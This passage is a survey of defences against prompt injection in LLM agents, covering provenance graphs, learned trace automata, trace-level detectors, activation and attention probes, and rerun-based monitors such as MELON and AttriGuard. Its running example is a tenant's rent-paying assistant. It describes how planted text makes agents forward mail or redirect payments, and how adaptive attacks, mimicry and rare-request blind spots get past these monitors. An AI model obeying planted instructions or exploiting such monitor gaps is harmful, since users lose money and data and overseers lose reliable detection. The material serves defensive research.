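If planted text in the invoice makes the agent forward her mail, the graph gains two arrows:

```
landlord's email  --led to-->    forward_mail
landlord's email  --supplied-->  recipient = stranger
```

Both arrows start at the email, and nothing connects the new call to the tenant's request. Changing the account number adds no arrows, because the email also supplies that number in months without an attack. A false claim in the summary does not change the graph.

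### Reconstructing a single run

*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from ByteDance that builds such a graph as the agent works and checks it before each tool runs. The system first draws a control-flow graph, which puts the prompts, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls and their results in order and links each choice of tool to the text that prompted it. It then draws a data-flow graph, which leaves out the reasoning and traces values into the arguments of the tool calls. Finally, it combines the two into a program dependency graph.

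Some relevant facts never appear in a trace. When a coding agent copies a project from the web, for example, the trace contains the address and a success message but not the new folder on the disk. AgentArmor therefore keeps one registry of what each tool reads and changes, and another of ratings for known data sources. It uses both to give the new folder the same rating as the web address it came from.

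Each item in the graph has an integrity rating and a confidentiality rating, both low, medium or high. Items without a rating of their own inherit one from their sources:

integrity = the lowest integrity among the sources
confidentiality = the highest confidentiality among the sources

Finally, AgentArmor applies rules to the rated graph. In the paper's worked example, a user asks an email agent to find messages from Alex, and one message contains a planted request to send Alex $10. The choice of the payment tool, the recipient and the amount all come from that message, so all three have low integrity. The payment tool's rule doesn't allow an email agent to make a payment with low-integrity arguments, so AgentArmor stops the call.

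The same reasoning would stop the agent from forwarding the tenant's mail. Her rent payment is harder to protect, because the amount and account number in an honest invoice also have low integrity. As with FIDES, a rule strict enough to block a payment to a thief's account would also block the honest one.

AgentArmor is more selective than a system that treats everything an agent does after reading an email as suspect, because it tries to work out which text influenced which call. It does this with a language model that reads the prompts, the earlier results and the agent's reasoning, then lists the likely sources of each choice and argument. If the model wrongly attributes the forwarding to the tenant's request, the call gets a high rating and the rules don't block it. An attacker can try to mislead the model, because the earlier results include any planted text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge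 that the model's errors leave room for attacks.

On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while utility in runs without an attack fell from 73% to 72%. AgentArmor ends the whole run when it finds a violation, so in the month of an attack the tenant would keep her money but her rent would go unpaid. In a timing comparison, AgentArmor took 20.9 seconds, mostly to build the graph, compared with 11.2 for Progent and 46.7 for CaMeL.

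Most of the attacks AgentArmor missed involved users who had told the agent to follow instructions in a file, in one case "landlord-notices.txt". AgentArmor then trusts the file, so it treats an instruction planted there as the user's own. Against the simplest type of injection, it caught only 40% of the attacks that would have succeeded with GPT-4o, although few attacks of this type succeeded even without a defence. Developers can switch off this trust in files, which catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate tasks.

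### Learning which steps follow which

Most of AgentArmor's rules are written in advance. A system that learns from recordings avoids much of this work if an agent's normal runs have enough in common. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) suggests that they do. It compresses each of twelve public collections of traces into a finite-state machine (a graph of states and the permitted moves between them). The machines have only 7 to 43 states but reproduce new traces almost perfectly, with a fitness score of at least 0.997. They were designed to predict failed runs, not to detect hijacks.

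This is compatible with Foerster and colleagues' finding that plans for the same task had little in common. These machines have one state for each kind of action, plus a starting state, so they record only which action may directly follow which. Two runs can therefore differ greatly overall and still consist of familiar pairs of actions. For the same reason, the machines accept any chain of familiar pairs, including chains that have never occurred in a run without a hijack.

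Praetor, a firewall that Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, bases on Forrest's approach, has a longer memory. Each of its states consists of a tool and the three calls before it. Praetor builds these states from recorded honest runs and draws an edge wherever one followed another. Each edge also has limits on the arguments:

| Kind of argument | What Praetor accepts |
|---|---|
| Number | Anything in the recorded range, plus a margin |
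| Ordinary text | Anything close enough in meaning to the recorded examples |
| Category or sensitive value | Only values that appear in the recordings |

If the tenant's past payments ranged from $1,180 to $1,200 and the margin were 5%, Praetor would accept amounts from $1,121 to $1,260. The account number should go in the last row, since an approximate match is not enough. Dang concludes that the defence ultimately depends on exact lists of sensitive values, and somebody has to specify which arguments are sensitive.

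While the agent runs, Praetor tracks the current state. It blocks any call that has no matching edge or breaks a limit, then stays in the same state so that the agent can try something else. For a customer-service agent with 15 tools, the graph had 450 states and allowed an average of 1.8 tools at each step. The check took about two milliseconds per call.

Praetor's results depended heavily on how many earlier calls each state included. Dang tested attacks that began with three legitimate steps and then made a harmful call. Every attack succeeded when states included one earlier call, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. Including more calls split the recordings into too many rarely visited states, and the share of honest tasks that Praetor broke rose from 2.0% with three earlier calls to 7.1% with five.

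In three structured workflows, including customer service, Praetor reduced the attack success rate from 79.0% to 2.2%. The rate was 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent, whose honest runs vary more. Among the multi-step attacks on the customer-service agent, 42% failed because they needed a tool that never appeared in the recordings, so a list of permitted tools would have stopped them too, without any knowledge of sequences. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) note in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that Dang also took the honest runs from one benchmark and the attacks from another, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

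The recordings must be free of attacks, because an attacker who could plant text while Praetor was learning might teach it to accept a hijack. Dang therefore recommends recording in an isolated environment with prepared requests, but these are likely to leave out the unusual things that real users ask for.

### Different orders, same task

A learned graph can also restrict the order of actions too tightly. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinic's agent that looks up a patient's symptoms, analyses them and then consults the relevant departments. If a patient has ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent may consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, and neither order is suspicious.

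TraceAegis handles this by sorting tools into levels according to their order in normal runs. The two departments end up on the same level, so it splits the run into two shorter paths, one from the symptoms to orthopaedics and one from the symptoms to psychiatry, and the order of the departments no longer matters. A language model then summarises when each path is appropriate, for example that knee or arm pain may lead to orthopaedics.

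TraceAegis checks a new run against the known paths first and the conditions second. A run that consults a department before looking up the symptoms fails the path check. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows a known path but fails its condition. Such a mistake could come from a faulty tool as easily as from an attacker, so TraceAegis only detects anomalies, and an investigator must determine the cause. It needs only the logs of a gateway between the agent and its tools, not the agent's prompts or reasoning.

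Splitting the runs made TraceAegis's alerts much more accurate. With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis detected 96% of abnormal clinic runs, and 97% of its alerts were correct. Without the split, only 65% of its alerts were correct. When the full system used the smaller model Gemma 3, 72% of its alerts were correct. Half of the test runs were abnormal, so a much larger share of alerts would be false in ordinary use, where hijacks are rare.

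Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis during a security exercise at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. It detected 132 of 140 deliberately altered sequences (94.3%). In one sequence, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before testing the code. The attack also replaced a link to legitimate code with a script designed to open an outside connection, and the testing tool ran that script. TraceAegis detected both the reversed order and the switch to a script.

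### Agent-Sentry's three layers

Agent-Sentry combines learned patterns with the sources of each argument. For every argument, the agent must report which earlier result or user message supplied the value, and whether it copied the value, derived it or generated it. Agent-Sentry assembles these reports into a provenance graph, and each action then goes through up to three layers:

| Layer | What it examines | Possible results |
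|---|---|---|
| Structural classifier | The sequence of calls and the sources of their arguments | Allow, block or pass on |
| Allowlist | Whether sensitive values are known and come from trusted sources | Allow or pass on |
| Language model as judge | Whether the action fits the user's request | Allow or block |

The classifier has two versions. One is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of an attack from 17 features of the graph. It allows the action if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and passes it on if the probability is in between. The other version combines eleven handwritten tests into rules, based on the combinations that occur in recorded honest and hijacked runs. Unlike Praetor and TraceAegis, Agent-Sentry learns from examples of attacks as well as from normal behaviour.

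The agent's reports of where its values came from are written by the same model that the attacker is trying to hijack. Agent-Sentry checks some of these reports. If the agent attributes an account number to the tenant's request, for instance, the software can look for that number in the request and in the emails the agent has read. This works for copied values, but a derived value may not appear in any source. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their checks reduce but don't remove the dependence on the agent's reports.

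The May 2026 version blocked 94.3% of successful injections on AgentDojo and AgentDyn and allowed 95.1% of honest runs. Those figures come from the rule-based version, with its rules and allowlist built from the same runs that it was then tested on. Sequeira and colleagues justify this by pointing out that Progent and CaMeL also received policies covering the whole benchmark. For an agent that will meet new requests, the results on other runs are more informative. The table includes Agent-Sentry Bench, a larger collection that the team made for the same seven agents, and gives the percentages of attacks blocked and honest runs allowed:

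| Built from | Tested on | Rules: blocked / allowed | Machine learning: blocked / allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same runs | 94.3 / 95.1 | Not tested |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Other runs from the same benchmarks | 93.2 / 87.1 | 91.2 / 69.1 |
| Agent-Sentry Bench | Other runs from the same benchmark | 95.3 / 89.3 | 96.8 / 96.4 |
| Agent-Sentry Bench | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 95.0 / 79.1 | 90.9 / 64.4 |

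The share of attacks blocked hardly changes from row to row, but the share of honest runs allowed varies from 64% to 96%. So when the recordings are a poor match for users' requests, the main effect is that more of their honest runs are blocked.

Much of the accuracy may also come from the judge. On Agent-Sentry Bench, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of honest runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as good as the full system. With a simpler prompt, those figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5%. The graph makes the system faster and less dependent on the judge's prompt, because the machine-learning version sends only 3.1% of actions to the judge.

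Sequeira and colleagues discuss a case much like the tenant's, in which a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file and the file contains a new account number. The first two layers can't resolve this case, so the judge checks where in the file the number appears. It should accept a number that is part of the bill and reject one that follows a command such as "use this account instead". Sequeira and colleagues admit that this check won't reliably stop a convincing fake invoice.

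### Rare requests

Suppose such a system has recorded a year of the tenant's rent payments, and the next month's run is different. Each difference could have an innocent cause:

| Change in the graph | Possible attack | Possible honest reason |
|---|---|---|
| The email leads to a message with an attachment | Planted text requests her private files | She asked the assistant to do what the email says, and the landlord needs her insurance certificate |
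| There is a second payment | Planted text adds a bill | The landlord has charged separately for a repair |
| The account number is new | A thief has altered the invoice | The landlord has changed banks |
| Nothing changes | The summary contains a false claim about next month's rent | It is an ordinary month |

The trace contains the same kinds of calls and sources in both cases. The cases differ in whether the landlord really changed banks or carried out a repair, which the agent's record of its own actions can't establish. A learned graph detects unfamiliar behaviour and treats it as a sign that the behaviour is unauthorised. But authorised behaviour can be unfamiliar, and an attacker can also imitate a familiar pattern, as mimicry attacks did with system calls.

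Praetor's errors on honest tasks were of this kind. It broke 2 of 100 honest runs that it had not learned from. About two-thirds of the calls it blocked belonged to rare sequences, and the rest had slightly unusual arguments. Praetor also deliberately removes some honest behaviour from its graph by dropping any state with fewer than three recorded onward steps, because so few examples are not enough to set reliable limits. Something the tenant does once a year might therefore stay forbidden even though it is in the recordings.

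More recordings help with requests that are merely uncommon. When Dang increased the recorded runs from 500 to 5,000, the share of honest tasks that failed fell to 0.2%. A company whose agent answers thousands of customers could collect that many, but one tenant's assistant probably couldn't. More recordings don't help with the landlord's new account number, because it won't appear in any past payment.

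The user can supply some of the missing evidence in the request. AgentDojo and AgentDyn requests typically refer the agent to a file for the account number, whereas many Agent-Sentry Bench requests include at least one sensitive value. This is one reason the machine-learning version allowed more honest runs on Agent-Sentry Bench, although it also had many more examples to learn from there. If the tenant typed the landlord's new account number into her request, the arrow to that argument would start at her message, and a different number taken from the invoice would stand out.

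## How reliable are such detectors when hijacks are rare and tools change?

TraceAegis, Praetor and Agent-Sentry all did well in tests that their own developers designed. In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues audited those tests and eight others like them. In the test sets that mixed normal runs with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share, and six did not include data from a second source. Hijacks will probably be far rarer in the sessions that a security team reviews, and the team's agents may use tools that are new to the detector. Abbasi and colleagues therefore built several simple detectors and measured how rare hijacks and unfamiliar tools affect their performance.

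### How rare hijacks are

The available counts, including Khodayari and colleagues' count from web pages, cover planted text, not hijacked sessions. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. When they replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small model carried out 19% of them.

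These figures don't translate into a hijack rate, because an agent may read many items in one session, attackers choose where to plant their text, and a search for hidden text misses attacks in plain view. But the figures suggest that most agents are hijacked in far fewer than one session in six, roughly the lowest share in the audited tests. Abbasi and colleagues calculated results for attack rates from 1% to 10%. The size of their test data set the lower limit, so their 2% figures are not an estimate of the real rate.

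### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 agent sessions, 20 of which contain a hijack. Its detector catches 80% of the hijacks and wrongly flags 20% of the other sessions. That gives 16 true alerts and 196 false ones, so only about 7.5% of the alerts are correct. This share is called precision, and it depends on three numbers:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of sessions with a hijack, R is the share of hijacks the detector catches (its recall), and F is the share of other sessions it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate). In the example, precision is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.196), or about 0.075. If half the sessions contained a hijack, the same detector's precision would be 0.8.

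The formula also shows what a published result might mean in practice. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, present one of the audited detectors, a small neural network that reads finished traces. In their test, where 45% of the runs contained a hijack, it caught 763 of 775 hijacks and raised 14 false alarms on 947 other runs, a precision of 98%. If those error rates stayed the same, precision would fall as follows:

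| Share of sessions with a hijack | Precision of the example detector | Precision of DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 10% | 31% | 88% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 6% |

TraceAegis had a precision of 97% on the clinic's runs, half of which were abnormal. By the same arithmetic, its precision would fall to about 40% if only 2% of runs were abnormal.

One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors is very close to the example. It combines counts of each tool's use with general features of the run, such as length. They set its alert threshold to catch 80% of the hijacks in the training data. On new runs, it caught 77% of hijacks and wrongly flagged 19% of runs without one. At a 2% attack rate, that gives a precision of 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. A reviewer would have to read about 200 of every 1,000 runs to find 15 of the 20 hijacks. Reading 200 runs at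 random would turn up about four, so the detector helps a team decide where to look, but a single alert is weak evidence of a hijack.

The same detector's AUROC, the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve, sounds much better at 0.879. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the alert threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked run scores higher than a randomly chosen run without a hijack, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC stays the same however rare hijacks become, because recall depends only on the hijacked runs and the false-positive rate only on the others. At a 2% attack rate, there are 49 other runs for every hijacked one, and on average about six of them will score higher than it does.

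Precision also depends on what the honest sessions look like. The test runs came from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a collection of 12,536 synthetic traces generated with a single language model. Some are "hard negatives", honest runs with content that resembles an attack. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary honest runs and 39% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the honest sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. A company whose agents handle security reports would probably be closer to the lower figure. Shire and Kim (2026) found a similar problem in *PIDS-Bench* with filters that screen text before a model reads it. One filter scored above 0.98 on a standard combined measure of precision and recall but still blocked about a third of a set of harmless texts about security-related subjects.

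### When the tools are new

Agents get new tools all the time, for instance when a company changes its payment provider. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of calls in the test runs whose tool also appeared in the training data. To isolate its effect, they hid a growing share of tool names from the detectors and left the runs otherwise unchanged. The table compares full coverage with zero coverage:

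| What the detector reads | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General features only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| General features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| General features and the order of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The detector that uses the order of tools performs best of the three when all the tools are known and worst when none are. A detector that ignores tool names matches it somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, and does at least as well once about half of the calls go to new tools.

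This happens because the order-reading detector represents every unfamiliar tool by the same "unknown" symbol, which never appeared in training. The detector therefore never learned what weight to give the symbol, and in practice the symbol pushed honest runs towards a verdict of "hijacked". Abbasi and colleagues reduced the problem with dropout, replacing a random 20% of the tool names with the unknown symbol during training. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, with no loss of accuracy on known tools. However, AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794, below that of the detector that ignores tool names.

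A detector's threshold can fail even if the detector can interpret unfamiliar tool names. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt DriftNet's design, which has this ability because it turns the text of each step into numbers. When they left one of AgentDrift's five domains out of training, the detector's AUROC on that domain stayed above 0.90. But with the original threshold, it caught only 35% of the hijacks in banking, and its false-positive rate on web tasks rose from 0.1% to about 11%. A team would therefore need to check the threshold on its own sessions, which is difficult if it has few confirmed hijacks.

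AgentDrift is an extreme test, since its domains have no tools in common. A similar experiment on AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal. However, Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, found a related effect in other data. A detector that used tool names and other metadata had an AUROC of 0.898 when the training and test runs shared tasks, but 0.640 when the test tasks were new. According to Zavrak, different tasks use different tools, so the detector had learned to recognise tasks instead of attacks. In AgentDrift, where all tasks in a domain share one set of tools, new tasks made no measurable difference.

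### From one benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues next trained their detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on 2,686 recorded AgentDojo runs. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. Only 7.5% of the tool calls went to familiar tools, but this can't fully explain the failure, because the rebuilt DriftNet and a detector that only counts words also failed. The AgentDojo runs can be classified, since the same designs reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks.

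The word-counting detector was almost perfect on AgentDrift, with an AUROC of 0.999, partly because the model that generated the data used different templates for different kinds of run. The word "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary honest runs and 5% of hijacked ones. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that a simple lookup of the fictional people and companies in AgentDrift classifies 86% of runs correctly. On AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in no honest run. They also appeared in 95% of the runs where the agent had resisted the attack, so a detector that relied on them would mostly be detecting attempted attacks, whether or not they succeeded. High scores on either benchmark may partly reflect how researchers produced the data. This applies to DriftNet too, so the 58% in the table above looks optimistic.

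Abbasi and colleagues can't tell which difference between the benchmarks caused the failure, because the tools, the attacks, the source of the runs and the definition of a hijack all changed at once. They tested only one pair of benchmarks in one direction, with 392 honest AgentDojo runs. A May 2024 version of GPT-4o produced 81% of the hijacked runs, and newer models may behave differently once hijacked. Apart from the rebuilt DriftNet and one released monitor, the detectors were the team's own simple designs, so the results don't directly measure how well Praetor, TraceAegis or Agent-Sentry work.

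Other kinds of detectors also transfer poorly. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen filters that screen tool results for injected text. With thresholds set to allow 1% false positives, one filter caught 95% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark and 2% of those in another benchmark, AgentDojo. Liu traced this gap to the filter's training data, which included more than a thousand complete BIPIA inputs. The filters generally worked, even on new attacks, when the text was in a form they had been trained on.

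### A monitor that did transfer

AlignmentCheck, which Meta released in 2025, prompts a language model instead of learning from traces. The prompt contains the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the model judges whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. In the version that Abbasi and colleagues tested, the prompt included the tool names and arguments but not the tool results, so the model never received the injected text.

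With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 on the AgentDojo runs, far above every detector trained on AgentDrift. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's instructions on AgentDojo, which may have helped. The monitor flagged 90% of hijacked runs but also 17% of those that weren't hijacked. At a 2% attack rate, about nine out of ten alerts would therefore be false (a precision of 0.096).

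A stronger model helped on only one benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the monitor flagged 3.8% of the honest AgentDojo runs, for a precision of 0.320 at a 2% attack rate. This figure is uncertain because there were few honest runs, and its plausible range is 0.20 to 0.59. On AgentDrift, the monitor with the same model flagged 31% of the runs without a hijack, including hard negatives, and precision was 0.054. Meta's own test on a private dataset gave a false-positive rate of 2.5% and a recall of 83%, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, which implies a precision of about 0.40 at a 2% attack rate. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, who developed the monitor at Meta, called it "still experimental" in *LlamaFirewall* (2025).

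AlignmentCheck was better at distinguishing successful hijacks from failed attempts. With Claude, it flagged 6% of the 4,987 runs in which an attack had failed, while the word-counting detector trained on AgentDojo flagged 31%. This matters to a reviewer because an agent that reads a malicious email and ignores it has done nothing that needs undoing.

### Reviewing a session or stopping an action

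All these precision figures are for finished sessions. If the tenant's assistant had sent her rent to a thief, a correct alert would have arrived after the payment. Pinjari and Saint-Germain note that DriftNet can't block an action, and Zavrak recommends his detector for audits and investigations. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation describes the tool as running while the agent works, but Abbasi and colleagues tested it only on recordings.

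Blocking is harder because the detector has to decide before the payment, without seeing the later steps that might make a hijack obvious. DriftNet, for instance, judges each step using the whole trace. False alarms also accumulate when a system checks every step and any alarm can stop the task. If a check wrongly blocked 1% of calls, independently of one another, it would interrupt 18% of honest tasks that needed 20 calls. In Liu's tests, one filter flagged 30% of harmless AgentDojo tool results, which would have stopped 60% of the tasks. One flagged result was only a notice that a password had been updated.

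A false alarm in an audit takes some of a reviewer's time, whereas a false block can leave the tenant's rent unpaid. The reviewer can also consult evidence outside the trace, such as by phoning the landlord to check a new account number. If the alert is correct, the tenant can ask her bank to recall the payment and can stop the assistant from paying that account again next month.

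## Can a hijack be seen inside the model or by rerunning the task?

Besides the trace, a runtime check can use two other kinds of evidence. One is the model's internal activity as it reads the landlord's invoice, which may change if the text contains an instruction. The other is whether the agent still proposes the same payment when the step is rerun with altered input.

### Activations before and after reading

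A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The last token's activations draw on all the text before it, so they partly reflect what the model is about to do. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used them to build a detector called TaskTracker. It records the last token's activations when the model has processed only the user's request, records them again when the model has also processed the outside text, and subtracts:

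change = activations(request and outside text) − activations(request)

Any text a model reads changes its activations, but an instruction tends to change them differently from plain information. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the difference, using questions paired with encyclopedia paragraphs, some of which contained an inserted task. A second version of their detector, TaskTracker, turns the activations into points and raises an alert if reading the text moves the point further than a set threshold.

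In 2024 TaskTracker's classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on six open models when tested on kinds of attacks it had not been trained on. On a harder private dataset, which included long documents and synthetic emails, AUROC was 0.934 before retraining and 0.989 afterwards. These tests used single requests with one block of outside text, not agents making a series of tool calls. Anyone deploying TaskTracker would also have to choose a threshold.

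Choosing a threshold could be difficult. With the model Mixtral 8x7B, the average distance was 0.55 for clean text and 1.57 for text with an injected task. When the user asked for a summary of an ordinary chatbot conversation, which contains requests, the average was 1.15. A threshold halfway between the first two averages would have flagged many of these harmless summaries. A landlord's "please pay within 14 days" might cause false alarms in the same way. A prompt that firmly told the model to ignore instructions in the conversation lowered the average for the summaries to 0.54.

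TaskTracker also detects attempted injections more than hijacks. The distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the injected task, so an agent that read a malicious email and ignored it could still trigger an alert.

### Where the model's attention goes

Each layer of a language model also contains attention heads, components that assign each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next step of the computation. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that an injected instruction drew some heads' attention away from the original instruction.

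To find those heads, they took 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a basic injected command. For every head, they measured how much attention went to the original instruction, then calculated the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) for each group. They kept a head only if

μ(clean) − 4σ(clean) > μ(attack) + 4σ(attack)

Only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B passed this test. The detector averages the attention that the selected heads give to the instruction and raises an alert if this average, which Hung and colleagues call the focus score, falls below a threshold. The model computes the attention weights anyway, so the method doesn't require an extra run.

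Attention Tracker's AUROC ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 in the original tests on five small open models. Narisetty and colleagues cite later work by Jia and colleagues in which it again scored 1.00 on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in another set, MMLU-PI. A simple adaptive attack raised the miss rate to 100%. As with the detectors that read traces, a high score on one dataset was a poor guide to performance on another.

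*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) retested Attention Tracker on agent tasks in October 2026. It used the same five models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how the method performs on current ones. Average AUROC was 0.97 on a set of simple prompts but 0.57, close to chance, on 51 cases from AgentDojo's banking and Slack environments. Kawasaki and Lee attribute the drop to the long, structured tool results that agents read. In the one model they examined head by head, about 42% of the attention heads attended more to the user's request during an AgentDojo attack, the opposite of the pattern Attention Tracker relies on.

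Their own version, AttnDA, uses all the heads and learns a positive or negative weight for each. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.94 when they trained it on other AgentDojo cases, but only 0.62 when they trained it on synthetic sentences like those Hung and colleagues had used. A classifier that read the last layer's activations showed a similar drop, from 0.91 after training on AgentDojo to between 0.54 and 0.59 after training on other datasets. This classifier is related to TaskTracker but doesn't subtract the activations recorded before the model read the outside text, so TaskTracker itself might do better or worse.

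Both methods require access to the model's internals. A company that runs an open model has this access, and so does the provider of a closed one. But if the tenant's assistant uses a commercial model over the internet, the assistant's developer normally receives only the output. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest running a second, smaller model as the detector. The developer could choose an open model for this, but its activations would show how the detector processed the invoice, and the model that controls the payment might process it differently.

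### Rerunning without the user's request

Comparing runs avoids this problem because it needs only the model's output. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on what it has read and very little on the user's request. If so, the agent should still take that action when the request is removed.

At each step, MELON runs the model a second time with the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one that tells the model to summarise the content and follow any instructions it finds. MELON saves every tool call from these masked runs, because the real agent may finish some of the user's task before it turns to the attacker's. It converts the calls from both runs into short descriptions and scores how similar they are in meaning. If a call in the real run scores above 0.8 against any saved call, MELON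 stops the agent before the tool runs. For payments, it compares only the recipient and the amount.

Suppose the invoice contains a planted instruction to forward the tenant's mail. In the masked run, the agent has no information about her rent but still proposes the same forwarding call as in the real run, so MELON detects the hijack.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average success rate of four standard attacks from 16.1% to 0.2%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 80% to 68%. Varying the threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 made little difference. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, but the two runs can be done in parallel.

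MELON wrongly stopped 9 of the 97 tasks that contained no hijack. At that rate, if 2% of tasks contained a hijack, more than four in five alerts would be false, even if MELON caught every hijack. One false alarm came from a request to pay a bill stored in a file, which is almost exactly the tenant's task. The bill included an instruction to transfer the total to a certain account. The masked run followed that instruction and proposed the same payment as the real run.

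Zhu and colleagues argue that these alerts are justified because the user has let an unverified document give the agent instructions. Nobody had checked the account number, but the alert doesn't depend on whether the number is correct. If the bill had only listed an amount and an account, the masked run would probably have produced a summary and no payment. MELON would then have allowed the real payment, even if the account belonged to a thief.

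MELON also can't detect attacks that change only what the agent tells the user. These made up 73% of the 66 missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined.

They call MELON provable because they derive an error bound for a version that uses n different neutral requests. Let μ be the average similarity score for an honest action and θ the alert threshold, with μ below θ. The chance of a false alarm is then at most

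exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.03%. But it assumes that the masked runs make independent errors. If a bill contains "please pay", most of the hundred runs are likely to propose the payment, so repeating the test doesn't help. The main experiments used one masked run per step and didn't test the bound.

### Rerunning with weaker outside text

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request and changes the outside text instead. It has a language model rewrite each tool result to keep the facts but sound less like an order. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ...". AttriGuard also turns structured data, which can resemble a tool call, into ordinary sentences.

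The agent's model then chooses its next step again, using the original request, its own earlier actions and the rewritten results. The earlier actions stay fixed because two independent runs could differ for harmless reasons. If the second run doesn't propose the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If the tool and arguments match, the call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. After blocking a call, AttriGuard warns the agent and lets it continue, so the agent could still pay the tenant's rent in the month of an attack.

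The two methods should treat the tenant's invoice differently:

| What the invoice contains | MELON | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord's account number, with no instruction | Allows the payment | Allows the payment |
| The landlord's account number and "please pay by transfer" | Stops the payment | Allows the payment |
| A thief's account number, with no instruction | Allows the payment | Allows the payment |
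| A planted instruction to forward her mail | Stops the forwarding | Blocks the forwarding |

AttriGuard allows an honest request for payment because the tenant's own request explains the call on its own. By the same reasoning, it also allows the thief's number, since the rewritten invoice still contains it. He et al. exclude cases where the user lets outside content fully determine a critical argument, and they acknowledge that tracing the cause of an action can't verify such content. They removed these cases and text-only attacks, 62 of 944, from their AgentDojo tests.

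On the remaining cases, no standard attack succeeded against AttriGuard with any of the four models. When there was no attack, agents using AttriGuard completed 67% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 58% undefended, and 54% with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 60% undefended. Llama's completion rate fell by about 20 percentage points on travel tasks. These can require up to 18 tool calls, and any of them might differ between the two runs and be wrongly blocked. Agents using AttriGuard took about three times as long as undefended agents. With Llama, they also used about twice as many tokens, not counting those used by the models that rewrite and judge.

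He and colleagues also retested MELON. With Llama 3.3, standard attacks succeeded 10.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% in MELON's own paper, though the two sets of attacks weren't identical. When the attacks were adaptive, 50 of 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded against MELON, compared with 4 against AttriGuard. He and colleagues developed AttriGuard, and neither model is current, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Every successful attack against AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a certain website. Such a visit can pass as research for the user's task, so the rerun doesn't lead AttriGuard to block it.

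### Radio signals from the computer

All these checks run as software, so an attacker who takes over the whole computer could switch them off or falsify their results. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) monitors the computer from outside, with radio receivers that pick up faint electromagnetic signals from its hardware. An agent's actions, such as analysing a database or compressing log files, often last several seconds and use the processor, memory and disk in different patterns, which ClawGuard learns to distinguish.

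Gan and colleagues tested ClawGuard on 12,232 recordings of 16 legitimate and 22 malicious actions. In their main test, it caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.16% of the legitimate recordings. They later found that one of their two radio frequencies had partly picked up changes in the processor's speed setting. With a better-chosen pair of frequencies, ClawGuard caught 90.3% of the attacks in a smaller set.

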